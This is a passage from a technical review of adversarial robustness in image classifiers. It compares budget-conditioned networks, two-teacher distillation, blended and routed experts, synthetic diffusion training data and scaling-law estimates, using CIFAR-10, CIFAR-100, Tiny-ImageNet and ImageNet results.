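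In its main results on CIFAR-10, the network reaches 93.85% clean accuracy when given a budget of ε = 0 and 45.16% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 when given ε = 8/255, so no single setting achieves both. The table shows how supplying the wrong budget affects accuracy (in per cent) under PGD.

| Budget supplied to the network | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
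|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |
| 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 |
| 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| The true budget each time | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

If a user expects clean images and supplies ε = 0, accuracy falls to 11.68% under an attack at 8/255. With ε fixed at 8/255, the network is an ordinary classifier with 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% PGD accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of Hou and Liu's separate network trained at 8/255, which had 84.07% and 43.10%. Fixing ε at 8/255 also gives higher accuracy against attacks at 4/255 than setting ε to 4/255.

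This advantage disappears under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 has 25.28% accuracy, compared with 31.29% for the separate network. With WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. From 2/255 upwards, Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results contradict their claim that their network matches or beats the best separately trained one at every budget and under every attack. The conditional ResNet-18's accuracy is 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the PGD results greatly overstate its robustness.

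The results are also weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, even under PGD. The conditional ResNet-18 has 54.99% clean accuracy and 34.01% at 8/255, while the best separate networks have 60.40% and 36.76%. One ordinary network trained at 4/255 is slightly more accurate than the conditional network on clean images and at every budget up to 4/255, and only half a point less accurate at 8/255. It also does not need to know the budget. The conditional WideResNet has clean accuracy close to that of the best separate network (68.48% against 69.84%), but its accuracy at 8/255 is much lower (21.82% against 39.61%).

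Hou and Liu leave unknown budgets to future work and suggest detecting attacks or estimating their strength. An attacker could then target the detector too, just as it could target the mixing network in adaptive smoothing. A fair test would either include the detector in the attack or fix the setting in advance and attack at every budget.

### Two teachers for one student

Distillation can combine an accurate network and a robust one into a new network, so neither original has to be kept. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) trains a student network on the predictions of both. Each training step alters images to fool the student, then trains it to match the accurate network on the original images and the robust one on the altered images.

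When a student learns from two teachers, one can easily dominate the other. An accurate network might give its chosen class a probability of 0.99, while a robust one spreads its probabilities more evenly, so the two teachers' predictions contain different amounts of information about the other classes. The method addresses this with temperatures, numbers that divide a network's output scores before they become probabilities. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, but 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at a temperature of 2. One part of the method balances the scale of the teachers' predictions, and another balances how fast the student learns from each teacher.

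MTARD, an earlier version of two-teacher distillation, uses adjustable weights to balance clean and robust accuracy. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) reports that MTARD achieves high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust method, and that its weights need tuning. The paper also reports that both accuracies improve with more teachers and with teachers that differ in design or adversarial training method.

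The student still trains on both goals with one set of weights, so distillation is a form of joint training with more informative labels. Conflicting gradients and shared normalisation could still cause problems. The main advantage of distillation is that only one ordinary network remains after training, so a tester can run AutoAttack on it directly, without having to consider a router, mixing network or extra input.

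### What each approach assumes and costs

The table adds Generalist's weight averaging for comparison.

| Approach | Main assumption | Cost at test time | What a fair attack must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | The experts share a design and remain close | One network | The final network |
| Blending predictions | The robust classifier is more confident when right | Two networks, plus any mixing network | The whole blend, with a substitute for steps that lack gradients |
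| Routing | The chosen expert is still suitable under attack | One expert and a router, with all experts in storage; twice that for a dual model | The whole model, each part and the router |
| Switching a small part | The user knows the attack budget | One slightly larger network | Every budget at each fixed setting, or the detector too |
| Distilling two teachers | One student can learn both tasks | One network | The student |

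Blending has the best evidence. MixedNUTS uses existing classifiers without changing their weights, so extra training cannot explain its gain over the robust classifier, and it was tested with attacks that account for the steps that block gradients. Blending also lets an operator replace the accurate classifier when a better one appears, without repeating adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, however, the two classifiers together have 499.5 million weights, compared with 267.2 million for the robust one alone. If only one network fits in memory, the practical choices are weight averaging, distillation and joint training.

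## How separate experts compare with more data and larger models

Generalist divides the task between two networks but trains both on the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images. The largest recent improvements have come from training one network, often a much larger one, on millions of synthetic images. This raises both clean and robust accuracy, though the best robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images.

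### The cost of robustness across 186 models

Papers on robust networks often leave out how accurate a comparable ordinary network would be. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied that comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The result depends heavily on which ordinary network serves as the reference:

- The best ordinary model on the public leaderboards of Papers with Code shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing robustness.
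- The median model on those leaderboards stands for a typical published classifier.
- An ordinary network of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

The table shows how far the robust models fall below each reference on average, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Data and attack budget | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
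|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

On ImageNet, more than half of the gap to the best model disappears when the architectures match. The best model, CoCa, was trained on billions of additional images. Bunzel also looked for the best model without extra data, but its accuracy is identical to the overall best on all three datasets, so the leaderboards probably don't label every model that was pretrained on extra data.

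About half of the architecture matches (94 of 184) are proxies, because nobody has published an ordinary result for the exact design. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. For the most robust CIFAR-100 network, Bunzel seems to have used the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the true gap for this network may be nearer 6 points. The average of 13.96 points from the ten exact matches is more trustworthy than the 17.47.

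The averages also include many older models. The ten most robust networks in each group trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

The measured gap in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Generalist's larger CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 91.03%, which is 2.3 points below that of its developers' ordinary network, 5.0 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and 8.5 points below that of the best ordinary model.

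### Synthetic training images

Schmidt's and Raghunathan's groups argued that adversarial training lacks data. If so, more images should help. Real images are not always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A diffusion model can learn from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then produce as many new ones as needed.

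By 2022, the leading CIFAR-10 networks that used no outside data were already trained on images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but switched to a newer generator, EDM. For their smallest set, they generated 5 million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth in every class. They then trained with TRADES and weight averaging on batches in which 30% of the images were real. With larger sets, they used every generated image and reduced the share of real images to 20%.

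The first row below is from earlier work with DDPM, and the other rows are later results with EDM. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million (DDPM) | 2,000 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
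| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Training on one million better images gave the same robustness as training on 100 million older ones, with 3.6 points more clean accuracy and a fifth of the training. More images, longer training and a larger network raised both clean and robust accuracy further. The new images also eliminated robust overfitting. These results support the view that much of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from poor generalisation rather than an inherent conflict.

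On Tiny-ImageNet, synthetic images helped much less when the generator was trained only on that dataset. A WideResNet-28-10 trained without synthetic images had 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy. Images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%, while images from one trained on the full ImageNet, which has many more real photographs, raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%.

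### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted the first ones for adversarial training. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. One of their formulas is

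loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

With good synthetic images, the formula implies that N and D should grow at about equal rates as the computing budget increases. By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the larger network. With a larger budget, a WideResNet-94-16 reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

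The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train their best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes current training methods and one family of networks.

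To find out why a ceiling might exist, the researchers took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4. If people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, the three humans' average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The group judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human average is 96.46%.

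Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not them. But the invalid images weaken the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. Yang's group found that real photographs of different classes are far apart, but an attacked photograph can evidently look like another class without coming near any real photograph of it. Some of the remaining robust error therefore comes from the test itself, and neither more data nor separate experts could remove it.

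### The strongest recent networks

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. It has the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as the network from Bartoldson's group, so it probably starts from that network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists Bartoldson's network first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and the network from Wang, Pang and colleagues first for CIFAR-100. MeanSparse has higher robust accuracy on both datasets, so those rankings may come from an older version of the leaderboard.

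VanillaBench has no models from after 2024. More recent work has moved from WideResNets to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report that a transformer trained by Wu and colleagues in 2025 on 50 million synthetic images reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. Huang, Chen and Lin raised these figures to 95.13% and 72.03% by using the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. They added a loss that pulls the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original with a little noise added. The diffusion model is not needed after training.

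This nearly eliminates the lead that combined experts had on clean images. Among VanillaBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks, MixedNUTS, the blend of two classifiers, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points. The single transformer has almost the same clean accuracy as MixedNUTS and 2.3 points more robustness.

On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models is still large. The most robust model in VanillaBench has 78.80% clean accuracy, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model, and 62.12% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues reached 76.86% clean and 55.53% robust accuracy with a smaller transformer.

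### Generalist beside these results

| CIFAR-10 model | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, WideResNet-32-10 | None | 91.03 | 52.91 |
| Standard training in Huang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
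| Huang and colleagues, transformer | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Generalist is more than 20 points less robust than the best network from Bartoldson's group, but that network has about nine times as many weights and processed 500 million images in training. Generalist's robust expert processes 6 million in 120 epochs, counting repeats. Bartoldson's group estimates training computation as proportional to weights times images, so their network used roughly 700 times as much. The comparison shows what each approach has achieved so far, but it is little evidence of whether separating the experts is a good idea.

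The WideResNet-28-10 trained on 1 million synthetic images is a fairer comparison for Generalist. It is no larger than Generalist's network and has the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 10.4 points higher. However, it trained for 400 epochs, over three times as long, and also required training a diffusion model and generating the images. A user who has the compute for this still gains far more from synthetic images than from a second expert.

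Generalist compares better without synthetic images, with 6.4 points higher clean accuracy and 2.4 points lower robust accuracy than the standard network in the table. But the diffusion model can also help without synthetic images, when it is used only as a teacher. With this teacher, Huang's WideResNet-34-10 reached 89.18% clean and 57.71% robust accuracy, 1.9 points below Generalist on clean images and 4.8 points above it under attack.

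### Whether experts add to data and scale

Neither Wang and Wang nor Wang, Mo and colleagues trained Generalist on synthetic images, and none of the papers on synthetic data discussed here includes such an experiment. It therefore appears that no one has tested whether weight-averaged experts still help when synthetic images enlarge the training set.

MixedNUTS in effect tests blending with more data and a larger model. Its robust classifier for CIFAR-10 has 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy, the same figures that Huang and colleagues list for a modified WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images. Adding an accurate classifier raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. A separate clean expert can thus still shift the balance after large-scale training, but here it did not raise both accuracies.

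The best clue to how Generalist would fare with more data is how other improvements have fared. Using the diffusion model as a teacher added 4.6 points of clean and 2.4 points of robust accuracy without synthetic images, but only 0.7 and 0.6 with 20 million of them and a slightly smaller network. IKL, a revised version of the TRADES loss, improved both accuracies without synthetic images, but with 20 million it gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Generalist's lead of 3.7 points in clean accuracy over standard training with the larger network would probably shrink too. Part of that lead may come from weight averaging, which the synthetic-data methods already use.

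There is also less left to gain on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images is only 3.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Pang and colleagues' best result with that design has a clean accuracy of 72.58%, 8.2 points below the ordinary network's 80.75%, so a useful clean expert should be easier to detect on CIFAR-100.

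Researchers could test this directly by repeating the WideResNet-28-10 run with 1 million synthetic images and adding a clean expert for the last third of training, which would increase the computation by less than a tenth. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained that network five times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracies varied by only about 0.15 points, so even a half-point gain would be noticeable. As with Generalist itself, the right control would be a single network. In this test, the weight on its TRADES robustness term would fall over the same epochs.
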